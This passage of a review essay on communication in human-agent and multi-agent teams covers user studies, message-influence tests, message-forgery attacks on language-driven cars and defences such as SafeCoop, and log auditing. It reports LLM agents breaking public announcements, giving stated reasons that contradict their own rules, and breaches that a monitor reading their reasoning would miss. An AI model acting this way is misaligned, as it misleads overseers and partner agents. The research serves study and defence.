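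Being able to predict what the agents will do does not always improve the team's performance. An operator may know exactly what a car is about to do and still be too late to stop it. Experiments with people have measured trust, prediction and team performance in various combinations, but a gain in one does not show that the others improved.

### Learning the agents' own code

In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) tested how well people could learn a code that agents had developed in training. Each participant worked with one agent on a nine-by-nine grid, where a parent had up to 20 steps to find a lost child. The child could send one numbered token to indicate its location. Participants played 20 trials as the parent and 20 as the child, and had to work out what the tokens meant while playing.

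The researchers recruited 106 people online and analysed the results of 76. One group used tokens that the agents had learned to relate to one another. Nine tokens covered the grid, and tokens close together on the screen generally stood for neighbouring areas. The other group's tokens were arbitrary labels, so a token's position on the screen gave no clue to its meaning.

Teams with the related tokens needed 12.7 steps on average, compared with 13.6 for teams with the arbitrary ones. Almost all of this difference came from trials in which the person was the child and chose the token, where the averages were 13.1 and 14.5. When the person was the parent and had to interpret a token, the type of token made no significant difference. Over the 20 trials, the time people took to choose a token also fell much more for those who sent related tokens than for those who sent arbitrary ones.

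These are measures of team performance and reaction time. The researchers did not ask participants what each token meant or how far they trusted the agent, and they found no direct sign that teams needed fewer steps as they practised. The experiment also had no group that used English. A child who could write "top left corner" would presumably have had nothing to learn, so the experiment shows a drawback of emergent codes that natural language should avoid, but not how much natural language would help.

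### When fewer messages helped

In a second experiment, Karten and colleagues looked at how many messages people can use. Each participant drove one car through a simulated junction that already contained five to nine agent-controlled cars. None of the drivers could see the other cars, so they relied on messages. At each step, the participant chose to go or brake.

The agents had learned to send messages at every step, at about half the steps or at about 30 per cent of them. The last was the lowest rate at which they still drove well with one another. The researchers recruited 142 people, kept 126 and assigned each person to one rate for 20 trials.

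| How often the agents sent messages | Trips completed without a collision | Average time per decision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every step | 74.6% | 1.12 s |
| About half the steps | 80.1% | 0.98 s |
| About 30% of steps | 79.1% | 1.16 s |

People did worst when they received every message. The researchers treat decision time as a sign of mental effort and suggest that constant messages overload people, while very rare ones are hard to remember. This fits research they cite on human teams, where performance is more closely related to clear, effective communication than to frequent communication.

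The differences are fairly small, and the evidence for them is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.026 suggests, because the statistical test treated about 2,400 trials as separate observations even though each person contributed many of them. The participants also saw warning triangles on a map instead of sentences. An intermediary program translated the agents' tokens into these triangles, which showed where other cars were likely to be. A person can take in several triangles at a glance but has to read sentences one after another, so it would probably take fewer written messages than triangles to overload someone.

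### Predicting a robot from its display

Karten's participants acted on messages without having to explain them. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* tested understanding directly. Participants watched a simulated environment for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Each person used four versions of the robot's display. The first showed only basic information, which is the first level of transparency. The second added the main reason for the robot's action, the third also showed its predictions, and the fourth also showed how uncertain its information was.

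The researchers questioned participants about the robot during the task. When the display included predictions, participants could anticipate the robot's future state better than with either of the simpler versions. They also understood its reasoning better than when the display gave the reason but no predictions. Apparently, a reason such as "saving time" is easier to understand when you can also see how much time the robot expects to save. Showing uncertainty as well did not improve the results further.

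Participants' trust was also highest when the display included predictions, and their workload did not differ significantly between versions. The choice of display had modest effects, accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation in comprehension and 10 per cent of the variation in trust. The paper does not report whether the squad did its job better. The display used icons, so the findings concern what a report should contain and provide little evidence about whether to put it in words.

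Other studies in the same review found different effects on workload. In one, operators performed better and trusted a planning agent more as it became more transparent, without extra workload. In another, information about a sensor's accuracy and uncertainty improved trust and performance but slowed decisions and raised workload.

### Household agents that speak

*Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a team more like those in earlier sections. Its agent, CoELA, used GPT-4 to plan, act and write messages while doing chores in a simulated home. Eight people each took the place of CoELA's partner and communicated with it through a chat box. They had the same information and possible actions as an agent in that role.

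Each person did ten trials, spread over four arrangements: alone, with CoELA, with a version of CoELA that could not communicate, and with an older planning program that sent messages from templates. After each trial with a partner, they rated the partner's communication, helpfulness and trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

When CoELA could communicate, trust averaged 6.3, compared with 4.7 when it could not, and teams needed fewer steps. In one conversation, the person reported progress and suggested which rooms each should search, and CoELA replied with a compatible plan. Between two CoELA agents, however, switching off communication did not significantly reduce performance. The researchers explain that messages take time and that the models of 2023 were not good at judging what a partner needed to hear. In this task, at least, English seems to have helped the human more than the other agent.

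The study measured trust and team performance but did not test whether people could predict what CoELA would do. The silent version also stopped the person from giving CoELA information, so the improvement may have come from what CoELA told the person or from what the person told CoELA. The reported p-value for trust is 0.0003, but only eight people supplied the ratings, and that value is too low if the test treated ratings from the same person as independent.

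*CaPo* (2024), which has agents discuss a joint plan before they act, compared its agents with CoELA using only three human participants. The participants rated CaPo higher for communication and trust, at 6.3 out of 7 on both. CoELA had to exchange information with people more often because it lacked a shared plan, and it sometimes failed to answer them. Three people cannot establish much, but the explanation is plausible because someone who has agreed to a plan in advance needs to hear only about departures from it.

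### Robots that talk to each other in front of people

A person may also overhear the agents. Williams, Briggs and colleagues, in *Is Robot Telepathy Acceptable?*, expected people to trust robots less if the robots passed on instructions silently. In a simulated nuclear disaster, 28 students and staff members told one robot how it and a second robot should search a room. The first robot repeated the instructions aloud to the second for some participants, while for others the second robot began to follow the instructions without the first robot saying anything to it. Human operators in a nearby room secretly controlled both robots.

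Participants' ratings of trust, cooperation and efficiency did not differ significantly between the two conditions. When the analysis adjusted for the gender that participants attributed to the robots, they found the first robot creepier when the exchange was silent. This could be a coincidence, since the questionnaire had 64 items. The study was also small, so it could have missed a real difference in trust.

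In *From One to Another*, Tan, Reig and colleagues had a stationary robot hand visitors over to a mobile one that would guide them. The stationary robot recited the visitor's request aloud, announced that it had sent the information, or did neither. There were 36 valid sessions, 12 for each version. People liked the stationary robot more when it recited the request (6.6 on a nine-point scale) than when it was silent (4.6). They considered the mobile robot more competent when the stationary one had recited the request or announced sending it. Trust did not differ significantly between versions, but it averaged 6 out of 7, which left little room for improvement.

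In every version, the robots coordinated by wireless signals. The recited sentence was for the visitor's benefit, yet some participants thought the mobile robot had understood it. People can therefore prefer to hear robots talk even when the robots do not need speech, and their approval does not show that they have learned how the robots coordinate. Neither study tested whether overhearing the robots helped people predict what they would do or improved the team's performance.

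Communication that people can hear but not understand may be worse than silence. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Bock (2023), in *Seriously, what did one robot say to the other?*, found that people trusted robots less and felt more excluded when the robots beeped at each other than when they communicated silently or in natural language. Being left out by co-workers in a manufacturing setting also threatened people's sense of belonging and reduced their motivation in a study of 117 people, described in Universität Bielefeld's *Artikel zu asymmetrischen Teamdynamiken in der Mensch-Roboter Kollaboration erschienen* (2026). That study examined exclusion in general, not messages.

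### Showing every message or summarising them

A supervisor who receives every message can easily fall behind. A summary is quick to read, but the supervisor has to trust that it leaves out nothing important, as well as trusting the agents' messages themselves. This applies whether the summary comes from another language model or from a program that follows fixed rules.

Suppose a car needs to overtake a parked truck while a bus approaches, and a remote operator is responsible for the car. The three vehicles exchange ten messages in ten seconds. The right-hand column shows what reaches the operator in a two-line report at the end.

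| Time | Message | In the report? |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 s | The car asks whether the opposite lane is clear. | No |
| 1 s | The truck reports an oncoming bus 250 metres away. | Yes, without the distance |
| 2 s | The car asks the bus to slow down. | No |
| 3 s | The bus agrees, provided that the car pulls out within five seconds. | Yes, without the condition |
| 4 s | The truck reports a possible cyclist behind the bus, with 60 per cent confidence. | No |
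| 5 s | The bus replies that it detects no cyclist but cannot see directly behind itself. | No |
| 6 s | The truck asks the car to wait until the bus has passed. | No |
| 7 s | The car replies that waiting would block a fire station exit. | No |
| 8 s | The truck repeats its request and asks the remote operator to decide. | No |
| 10 s | The car announces that it is pulling out. | Yes |

The two-line report is:

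> Bus approaching; it has agreed to slow down.
> Car is overtaking the parked truck now.

The ten messages, as written here, contain 109 words and would take about 27 seconds to read, almost three times as long as the exchange lasted. The 15-word report takes less than four seconds to read. Everything in it is true, and an operator responsible for many vehicles would probably see no reason to intervene.

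The operator does not learn that a cyclist may be behind the bus, or that the truck objected to the plan. The bus's offer also expired at eight seconds, two seconds before the car pulled out, so the bus may already be speeding up again. The most serious omission is the truck's request for a decision. In terms of the three levels, the report covers the vehicles' actions but none of the uncertainty about what will happen next.

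An operator is unlikely to notice such omissions, because a summary that leaves out an objection reads as smoothly as one with no objection to report. A long run of good summaries may make operators even less likely to notice. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes similar behaviour with RoboLeader, a planning agent that acts as an intermediary between an operator and a team of robots. RoboLeader reduced people's workload and improved their performance, but when it had a high level of autonomy, they became complacent and relied on it too much.

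Fixed rules could limit the author's freedom, for example by requiring every report to include unresolved objections, expired conditions and requests to the supervisor, with each line linked to the original messages. The operator could use the links to check a doubtful line, though not during an overtaking manoeuvre. Applying the rules would also require a reliable way to recognise objections, which is difficult if an agent writes "Are you sure?" instead of "I object."

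The timing of the report matters as much as its content. At eight seconds, the software could have interrupted the operator with "Truck asks you to decide: car wants to overtake, possible cyclist behind the bus." This takes three and a half seconds to read, but the car pulls out after two. The operator can decide only if the car has to wait for an answer, which here would keep the fire station exit blocked.

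## Whether messages reflect what the agents do and why

An operator who reads the agents' messages in time can still be misled by them. Suppose the car behind the truck broadcasts "I am waiting because a van is coming." The operator may want to know whether this matches what the car has detected and plans to do, whether it changes what other vehicles do, and whether the van is why the car is waiting. A message can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. The car may report a real van without affecting other vehicles, or report a van that doesn't exist and cause them to stop. It may also report a real van and wait as announced when it would have waited anyway.

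### Signalling without listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, and positive listening if the messages it receives change its behaviour. Positive signalling does not require honesty, since the messages of a truck that said "clear" exactly when it saw a van coming would correlate perfectly with what it saw.

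One might expect agents to signal only if somebody listens. Lowe and colleagues tested this with two neural networks that exchanged symbols and then each chose an action. Their rewards came from tables that both could see and that changed at random every round. To measure signalling, the researchers calculated the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and its own next action $a$:

$$SC = \sum_a \sum_m p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

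The score is zero if the message reveals nothing about the action. In games with two actions, it averaged 0.202, and one agent visibly announced its next move. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random symbol before it arrived, so that what an agent sent could not affect anyone. The score was almost the same, at 0.198.

Because the same internal layers produced both the action and the message, the message reflected the action even when nothing had trained the network to communicate. With separate networks for messages and actions, the score fell to 0.028. The receivers had little reason to listen, because they could predict the other agent's move about as well from the reward tables alone. When the researchers changed the messages in ordinary games, their measured influence was within 2 per cent of its minimum in 89 per cent of games with two actions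 and 99.9 per cent of games with eight.

A correlation between a message and the receiver's action can mislead in the same way. The 2021 paper *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, for example, measures listening by how accurately a program can predict an agent's actions from the messages that agent receives. But if the truck and the car can both see the van, the truck will say "hold" and the car will brake, even if the car ignores the truck.

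### Swapping the message

To find out whether the car listens, a researcher can keep its observation fixed, swap "hold" for "go" and compare how likely it is to brake. Here are two cars that behave identically in normal traffic:

| Situation | Message | Chance that car A brakes | Chance that car B brakes |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Van coming | "Hold" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Van coming | "Go" (swapped) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
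| No van | "Go" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| No van | "Hold" (swapped) | 0.9 | 0.1 |

An ordinary log contains only the first and third rows, which are the same for both cars. Swapping the messages shows that car A relies on the truck's messages and car B relies on its own camera.

The size of the effect is the mutual information between message and action for a fixed observation $o$:

$$I = \sum_m q(m)\sum_a p(a \mid o,m)\,\log_2\frac{p(a \mid o,m)}{\sum_{m'} q(m')\,p(a \mid o,m')}$$

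Here $q(m)$ is the probability that the researcher presents message $m$. If "hold" and "go" are equally likely, car A brakes half the time on average. The value for "hold" is $0.9\log_2(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\log_2(0.1/0.5)$, or 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.53 bits. The value for "go" is the same by symmetry, so the influence, which is their average, is also about 0.53 bits. An influence of 1 bit would mean the message completely determined whether the car braked. If the chance of braking stayed at 0.5 after either message, every logarithm would be zero, making the influence zero.

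The result would also be 0.53 bits if the car braked after "go" and drove on after "hold". The test therefore detects influence but not language drift. To detect drift, the researcher also has to check which action each word makes more likely.

The result also depends on how the researcher chooses replacement messages. If the truck says "hold" 99 per cent of the time when a van is coming, and the researcher draws replacements at the same frequencies, nearly all of them will be "hold" again. The measured influence on car A would then be only about 0.02 bits, although the car would react strongly to "go". *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019) avoids this by drawing replacements uniformly from the vocabulary. In its game, one agent has a fruit, the other has two tools, and they must pick the better tool for the fruit. Among agents without memory, communication raised success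 from 85 to 97 per cent. The share of games in which each agent influenced the other rose from 1 to 88 per cent, so the swap test can also confirm genuine communication.

Deleting the message is a less reliable test. Lowe and colleagues note that neural networks are sensitive to unusual inputs and may fail when a message is missing, even if it never contained anything useful. The same could happen to an LLM when a message is missing from its prompt. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore replays each decision under seven conditions. These include the partner's real message, no message, irrelevant text, irrelevant text formatted like a partner's message, and the agent's own words attributed to its partner. Comparing them can show whether an agent responds to the content, to the supposed source or just to the presence of a message.

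Low influence isn't always a fault. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, counts an agent as listening if it processes a message and then rejects it. A car that receives the message "go" but detects a cyclist in its path should stay stopped, even though it would score zero on the swap test for that observation. So the test also needs other observations, such as an empty road that the car can only partly see.

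### What agents reason, state and do

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured separately whether LLM agents do what they state and whether what they state follows from their reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner each played 200 hands of simulated Texas Hold'em poker, with the same model in all four seats and a different prompt for each seat. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and a line labelled DECISION before the action. The agents sent each other no messages, so this line is only a stand-in for an announcement.

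The action contradicted the stated decision in 0.7 per cent of cases for Haiku, 1.8 per cent for Flash-Lite and 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek, although only 62 per cent of DeepSeek's answers contained a usable line. When Wang had a program infer the decision from phrases in the reasoning, the apparent mismatch rose to 26 per cent for Haiku and 22 per cent for Flash-Lite. Most of these mismatches were errors by the program, which often picked an option that the agent had mentioned but rejected. Software that checks cars' messages could make the same mistake with a message such as "I could overtake now, but I'll wait."

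Wang then had Haiku agents write out their equity (the estimated chance of winning the hand), the estimated pot odds (the cost of staying in as a share of the resulting pot), a rule they had been given, and their decision. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call (match the current bet). In one case an agent estimated equity at 0.42 and pot odds at 0.167 and restated the rule correctly. By its own figures it should have raised, but it called and wrote that the hand was only of marginal strength.

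Of 1,928 complete answers, 62 per cent matched a reference action that Wang calculated from simulated hands. Wang could analyse 653 of the remaining answers. Poor estimates explained 38 per cent of these, 29 per cent were close calls, and in 33 per cent the agent's decision contradicted its own rule. Of the contradictions, 99.5 per cent were too cautious. In a follow-up run, an instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut contradictions from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions. DeepSeek contradicted its rule in 8 per cent of its analysable errors, so the problem depends on the model.

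The breakdown covers only decisions that also differed from the reference, so it may miss contradictions that still led to the expected action. Asking for labelled steps could change how the agents decide, and the evidence comes from a single card game. Still, the same pattern would matter in driving. Suppose a car estimates a nine-second gap in the traffic, needs six seconds to overtake, and has a rule to go if it has at least two seconds to spare. It decides to wait and tells the other vehicles that the gap is too short. They can probably rely on it to wait, but the reason it gave is wrong, because its own estimates leave three seconds to spare.

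### Promises to agents with other interests

Agents are much less reliable when they announce plans to others whose interests conflict with theirs. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. The groups used GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick or Claude Opus 4.6.

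GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 96.7 per cent of the time in the Diner's Dilemma, where the group splits the bill and each member gains by ordering the expensive meal. It broke them only 15.3 per cent of the time in Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Claude's rate ranged from zero in Weakest Link to 61.9 per cent in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one agent must bear a cost or all of them lose. Llama's ranged from 10.2 per cent, in a fishing game, to 98.6 per cent. Agents in the fishing game can gain by taking more than their share, so shared interests don't fully explain when the models keep their announcements.

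The Llama agents also broke nearly all their announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, but they did so by announcing that they would order the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. This left each of them with an average payoff of 2.99, compared with 2.00 for the GPT agents. The false announcements did the group no apparent harm, but anyone who read only the public messages would have expected the agents to order the expensive meal.

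In the conditions with the most broken announcements, agents had already written over 90 per cent of the breaches into their private plans, so an investigator with access to the plans could have predicted those breaches. GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma was an exception, with only 4.5 per cent planned. Like the announcements, the plans are text that the model generates, and Shi and colleagues describe their measure as self-reported premeditation, not verified intent.

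Their other 2026 paper, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, seems to find the opposite. Shi, Zhang and colleagues assigned public promises to nine models, which broke them in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. A language model rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises, and for most of the models it usually found no acknowledgement of the breach. The difference may come from the prompts. The agents with private plans had to write their intended announcement and intended action side by side, while the models in this paper were given promises they had not chosen. A monitor that searched the reasoning for admissions would have missed most of these breaches, but comparing each promise with the action would have caught them all.

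A further problem in mixed groups was that some models treated announcements as binding and others largely ignored them, which produced unequal payoffs from the first round to the last. Cars from two manufacturers could likewise both use the message "I will wait" but differ in how far they rely on it.

### Private reasoning and public messages

In systems such as CoopReflect, agents reason privately before they write to one another, so their chain of thought can shape a message without appearing in it.

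An agent's private text can reveal what its messages leave out. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) measures hoarding by the gap in length between agents' private and public messages, which averaged 83.5 and 40 words in its experimental markets. A shorter message isn't necessarily deceptive, since a truck that sends "hold" to a car after three paragraphs of reasoning may have omitted only what the car doesn't need.

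Public messages also affect private reasoning. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), once agents could communicate, they reasoned less about the payoff of a single round and more about maintaining cooperation. GPT-5 mini gave its partner's earlier signal as a reason to cooperate. The signal may have influenced its decision, but confirming this would require replacing the message with a different one and checking whether the decision changes.

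Testing a stated reason requires a different swap. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and reruns the agent from that point. If the answer does not change, the agent probably did not depend on that step. For the truck that says "Wait, a van is coming", a researcher could remove only the van from the input. If the truck tells cars to wait 95 per cent of the time with the van present, a drop to 10 per cent without it would show that the van matters, while an unchanged rate would mean the stated reason is probably false.

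This test can fail to reveal a reason when the truck has two and either would be enough. If a cyclist is also in the lane, the truck still sends the warning after the van is removed, even though the van alone would have triggered it. The researcher would have to remove each one separately and then both. These tests also require the agent's software, its exact settings and a recording of its input, which another manufacturer may refuse to share.

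*Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "faithful" in another sense. Its method has an agent audit and repair its reasoning before acting, and counts a step as unfaithful if the available evidence does not support it well enough. A step can meet this standard and still have no effect on the decision. For example, the truck's camera fully supports its claim about the van. But the audit could catch a truck that reported a van without evidence. The paper also warns against treating agreement as proof, because repeated attempts by one model can share the same unsupported assumption. Five cars that run the same model and agree about a shadow could all be wrong for the same reason.

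### Mistakes, attacks and conflicting interests

A receiver can get the same false message from three kinds of sender, but an investigator would find different evidence for each:

| Sender | Example | Sender's own records | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | Its camera misses the van and it reports a clear lane | Agree with the message | Compare with other vehicles' sensors |
| Compromised | An attacker changes "van coming" to "clear" | May differ from what arrived | Compare the sent and received copies |
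| Conflicting interest | It invents a van so that others let it go first | May contain a different observation or plan | Compare with sensors and its later actions |

The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) calls inaccurate or fabricated exchanges between agents "communication hallucinations". They can be unintentional. A likely example is the LangCoop car that apparently copied its partner's destination into its own plan.

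When a sender is compromised, the agent itself may still be honest if something else altered its message. In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), LLM agents in a coordination game report a choice, a confidence level and a one-sentence justification. A program then reverses the choices that some of them report, and nobody tells the agents whose reports were changed. Attackers can also take over the agent itself, and then its own records may be false too.

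Conflicting interests are less of a problem in teams that share a reward, but road vehicles have different owners who all want to arrive on time. Cicero rarely broke explicit promises, but it had a reason to when doing so would help it win.

He, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *To trust or not to trust* that LLM agents treat every incoming message as equally reliable. Their remedy scores messages for factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity and writing quality, using the receiving model's attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each part of its input. In an example from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, flawed messages drew more attention than sound ones, and different flaws activated different parts of the network. A simple classifier turns these patterns into six probabilities, and the system blocks a message if any of them is too high.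 It also keeps a record for each sender, so operators can restrict an agent that repeatedly sends bad messages.

The attention-based scores separated good from bad messages more clearly than GPT-4o's ratings did. But the classifier learned to judge factual accuracy from an existing collection of general claims. The sentence "The opposite lane is clear" doesn't show whether a van is there now. A false report can be relevant, unbiased, clear and well written, so the receiver also needs evidence from the road.

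### Attacks on cars that use language

*SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested false messages and defences in 32 scenarios in the CARLA simulator, each with four LangCoop cars. The researchers dropped messages, delivered old ones, or used a language model to alter their content, for example by removing an object or describing fog as clear weather. In the last attack, they also invented extra vehicles to back up the false reports.

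The defence combines three checks. A "firewall" model checks each message for harmful information or signs of malicious intent. A second model converts the sender's description to the receiver's point of view and compares it with what the receiver's cameras show. The third check compares the message with other vehicles' reports, the receiver's observations and the sender's previous messages. Each check gives a score from 1 to 5, where higher means more suspicious, and the system rejects the sender's messages if the average exceeds 2.5.

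| Messages | Driving score, no defence | Driving score, with defence | Detection (F1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Genuine | 55.9 | – | – |
| None | 34.7 | – | – |
| Some lost | 39.6 | – | 51% |
| Delayed or repeated | 42.3 | 46.3 | 33% |
| False content | 30.3 | 51.3 | 62% |
| False content and invented vehicles | 35.1 | 52.6 | 67% |

The detection figure combines the share of flagged senders that were really compromised with the share of compromised senders that the system flagged.

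Cars that received false messages did worse than cars that received none, completing 43 per cent of their routes compared with 56 per cent. They had fewer collisions, but they also covered less ground. The defence recovered about four fifths of the lost driving score. Surprisingly, adding invented vehicles weakened the attack. The tables give no error margins, so small differences may not mean much.

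Old messages were the hardest to detect, probably because they were true when the sender wrote them and contained no sign of malice. The firewall alone scored 41.0 against them, slightly lower than the score with no defence. Adding the comparison with the cameras raised this to 45.2, and adding the third check raised it to 46.3. Against false messages about invented vehicles, the firewall alone scored 49.3, and all three checks together scored 52.6.

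None of this fully protects the car behind the truck, which asks for a message because it can't see the opposite lane. If an attacker changes the truck's report to "clear", the firewall finds nothing harmful, and the car's cameras can't show that the report is false. Suppose both checks give a score of 1, and the third gives the maximum of 5 because another vehicle can see the van. The average is 2.33, so the system accepts the message. Designers could let a single strong contradiction block a manoeuvre, but a faulty or malicious vehicle could then stop the others at any time.

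The checks are also slow. With GPT-4.1 they took 0.98 seconds, while Gao and colleagues put the requirement for real-time driving at 0.02 to 0.5 seconds. Gemini 2.5 Flash took 0.74 seconds and detected more attacks. GPT-4.1-mini was as fast as Gemini but reached a detection score of only 14 per cent. The simulator paused until every model had answered, so the driving scores don't reflect these delays.

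### What an unreliable message is worth

A readable channel may be worse than useless if its messages can be mistaken, forged or insincere, because it gives people false confidence. The SafeCoop results support this for receivers that believe every message, but they do not show that an unreliable message contains no information.

Suppose a van is present on 30 per cent of the occasions when a car wants to overtake. If the truck's reports are right 95 per cent of the time, the chance of a van after it says "clear" is

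$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.05}{0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.7 \times 0.95} \approx 0.02$$

If the truck is right only 80 per cent of the time, the chance is about 10 per cent. Both figures are much lower than 30 per cent, but still too high to overtake blindly. A car that assumes the truck is always right will eventually hit a van, but one that knows how reliable the truck is can use the report to decide whether to edge forward for a better view.

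People can also still check messages against camera recordings and the cars' paths. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) defines deception as a mismatch between what an agent declares and what it then does, so identifying it doesn't require guessing the agent's private motives. Agents can use each neighbour's past consistency to judge its next declaration. But such a reputation can go out of date quickly. Claude agents in the Diner's Dilemma broke every announcement in the first round and only 6 per cent in the second.

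These checks cover only what a message openly states, but text can also carry meaning that human readers do not see. The checks are weakest at testing the reasons agents give for their actions. A truck that holds back every car by warning of an oncoming van would pass both checks whenever a van happened to be coming. People would discover that this reason was false only if they reran the truck's software without the van or noticed the same warning on an empty road.

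## Auditing joint behaviour from the message record

An auditor reads the messages after the task is over, usually because something went wrong. Auditors have more time than a van driver or a remote operator, but they can neither ask the agents for a clearer explanation nor see the road as it was. If the system failed to record something, the only way to recover it is to run the system again.

### What to record besides the sentences

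Suppose a log contains only the sentence "Hold, van coming." An auditor cannot tell from it whether the truck warned the car in time, whether the warning arrived or whether the car responded. Answering those questions takes other records:

| Record | What the auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Sender and intended receivers | Who made the claim and who should have acted on it |
| Time sent and time received | Whether the warning arrived before the car decided |
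| What the sender had observed | Whether the truck had grounds for the warning |
| The receiver's complete input | Whether the car's model had the warning when it decided |
| The command and movement that followed | Whether the car stopped |
| Protection against later changes | Whether anyone has altered the log |

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much some of these records help. They collected 220 failed runs from three systems of LLM agents that answer questions or repair software. For each step, they stored the step number, the agent's name, the agent's complete input and output, and any exchange with tools. They also stored information about each run, such as the agents' prompts and the system's design. Step numbers can stand in for clock times in these systems because only one agent acts at a time, unlike vehicles, which act simultaneously.

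An LLM-based program then read each log and named the agent and the step responsible for the failure. The researchers repeated the test with parts of the log missing:

| What the program could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No general information about the run | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

A log of messages without the agents' observations is closest to the last row. Adding the missing records raised the program's accuracy by about a fifth for identifying the agent and three quarters for identifying the step.

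Protecting a log against later changes does not depend on the language of the messages. A common method uses a hash function $H$, which turns any text into a short string of characters that is practically certain to change if the text does. For each entry $e_n$, the system calculates

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, e_n)$$

Each value therefore depends on all the entries before it. If someone changes "van coming" to "clear" in the fourth entry, $h_4$ and every later value no longer match the log. The log's owner could recalculate them all, so the system must also regularly send the latest value to an outsider, such as an insurer. This can reveal changes to the entries, but not whether the entries were true or whether the vehicles logged everything they exchanged.

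### An envelope around free text

Agents can send a natural-language message inside a structured envelope, which has fixed fields that software fills in. KQML messages already had such fields for the sender and receiver.

The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), a standard from the industry body Ecma International, relies much more on natural-language sentences. *Use of Natural Language for Agent Communication* (Verma, Bertino and colleagues, 2026) recommended this approach to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. In the paper's example, an agent registers with a directory by writing that it is running on a particular host at port 1430. The directory's language model converts the sentence into a web address. If the directory later changes how it stores addresses, agents can keep writing the same sentence.

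The envelope in their draft labels the kind of content, such as text, images or sound, and the receiver's model interprets the rest. The draft specifies no fields for the sender, the time or a signature. It does suggest that future standards list what a message must convey. For example, a registration should identify the agent's host, port, owner and the provider of its security certificate. But the agent could word these details in any way, so an auditor would have to find the owner's name in the text and check it against other evidence.

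The draft recommends that the receiver, after converting a message, send back a description of what it stored so that the sender can compare it with the intended meaning. This would help auditors considerably. In the motorway merge, a reply such as "You will stop before the merge point" would have exposed the second meaning of "yield" before the cars acted on it. The check works only if the receiver's model describes its stored data correctly.

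Verma and colleagues report that NLIP is secure and adds little or no overhead, but give no figures. Their working draft expired in August 2026.

### Proposals to record agreements and beliefs

Even a message with a complete envelope may leave it unclear what the agents agreed. *Liquid Interfaces* (Correa de Sá, Lopes Filho and Schmiedel, 2026) proposes a protocol in which each message's type marks a stage of the negotiation. One agent states an intention, others make offers, and the agents accept or reject the offers before anyone can act. Agents sign binding messages, such as acceptances, with a private cryptographic key, which makes it hard to deny later that they sent them.

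An auditor could then reconstruct an outcome from the stated intention and the negotiated terms, much as Singh's public commitments would allow. However, the protocol requires agents to dissolve every agreement when the task ends and treats any that persists as a violation, so a separate log would have to keep copies for the auditor. Correa de Sá and colleagues leave evaluation to later work. They also consider the protocol unsuitable for tasks with strict real-time limits, which would rule out most of the driving examples.

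In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that agents keep a record of what they take to be true. They use "belief" as an engineering term and do not claim that models have beliefs as people do. Each entry contains the belief's strength and uncertainty, the evidence for it, the source's reliability and the belief's vulnerability to manipulation. When the truck reports a van, the car's entry for "the lane is clear" might fall from 0.9 to 0.1, with the truck's message attached as evidence. A filter rejects changes that have weak evidence and seem to exploit a vulnerability.

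Li and colleagues tested how well a prototype blocked attacks. Across 1,013 cases of deception involving images and text, the share of unsafe responses fell from 67.9 to 8.2 per cent, and the prototype wrongly blocked 1 per cent of harmless cases. Across 400 cases of attacks on agents' tools and memory, the success rate fell from 6.5 per cent to zero. These tests did not measure whether the records help anyone find the cause of a failure. Because a language model writes the entries, they may be as unfaithful as its other explanations.

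### Six messages before a collision

Suppose a car overtaking a parked truck collides with an oncoming van. The van's sensors recorded the impact at 9 seconds, and an investigator has this log:

| No. | Time sent | Sender | Receiver | Message |
|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 s | Car | Truck | Is the opposite lane clear? |
| 2 | 1.0 s | Truck | Car | Clear. |
| 3 | 2.0 s | Car | Truck | I will overtake when the cyclist beside me has passed. |
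| 4 | 5.0 s | Truck | Car | Van 60 metres away at 15 metres per second. Hold. |
| 5 | 5.5 s | Car | Truck | Cyclist has passed. Overtaking now. |
| 6 | 7.0 s | Truck | Car | Stop. Van 30 metres away. |

The investigator can first check the truck's figures. A van 60 metres away, travelling at 15 metres per second, would reach the truck in 4 seconds. That fits both message 6 and the time of the impact, so the figures were probably right.

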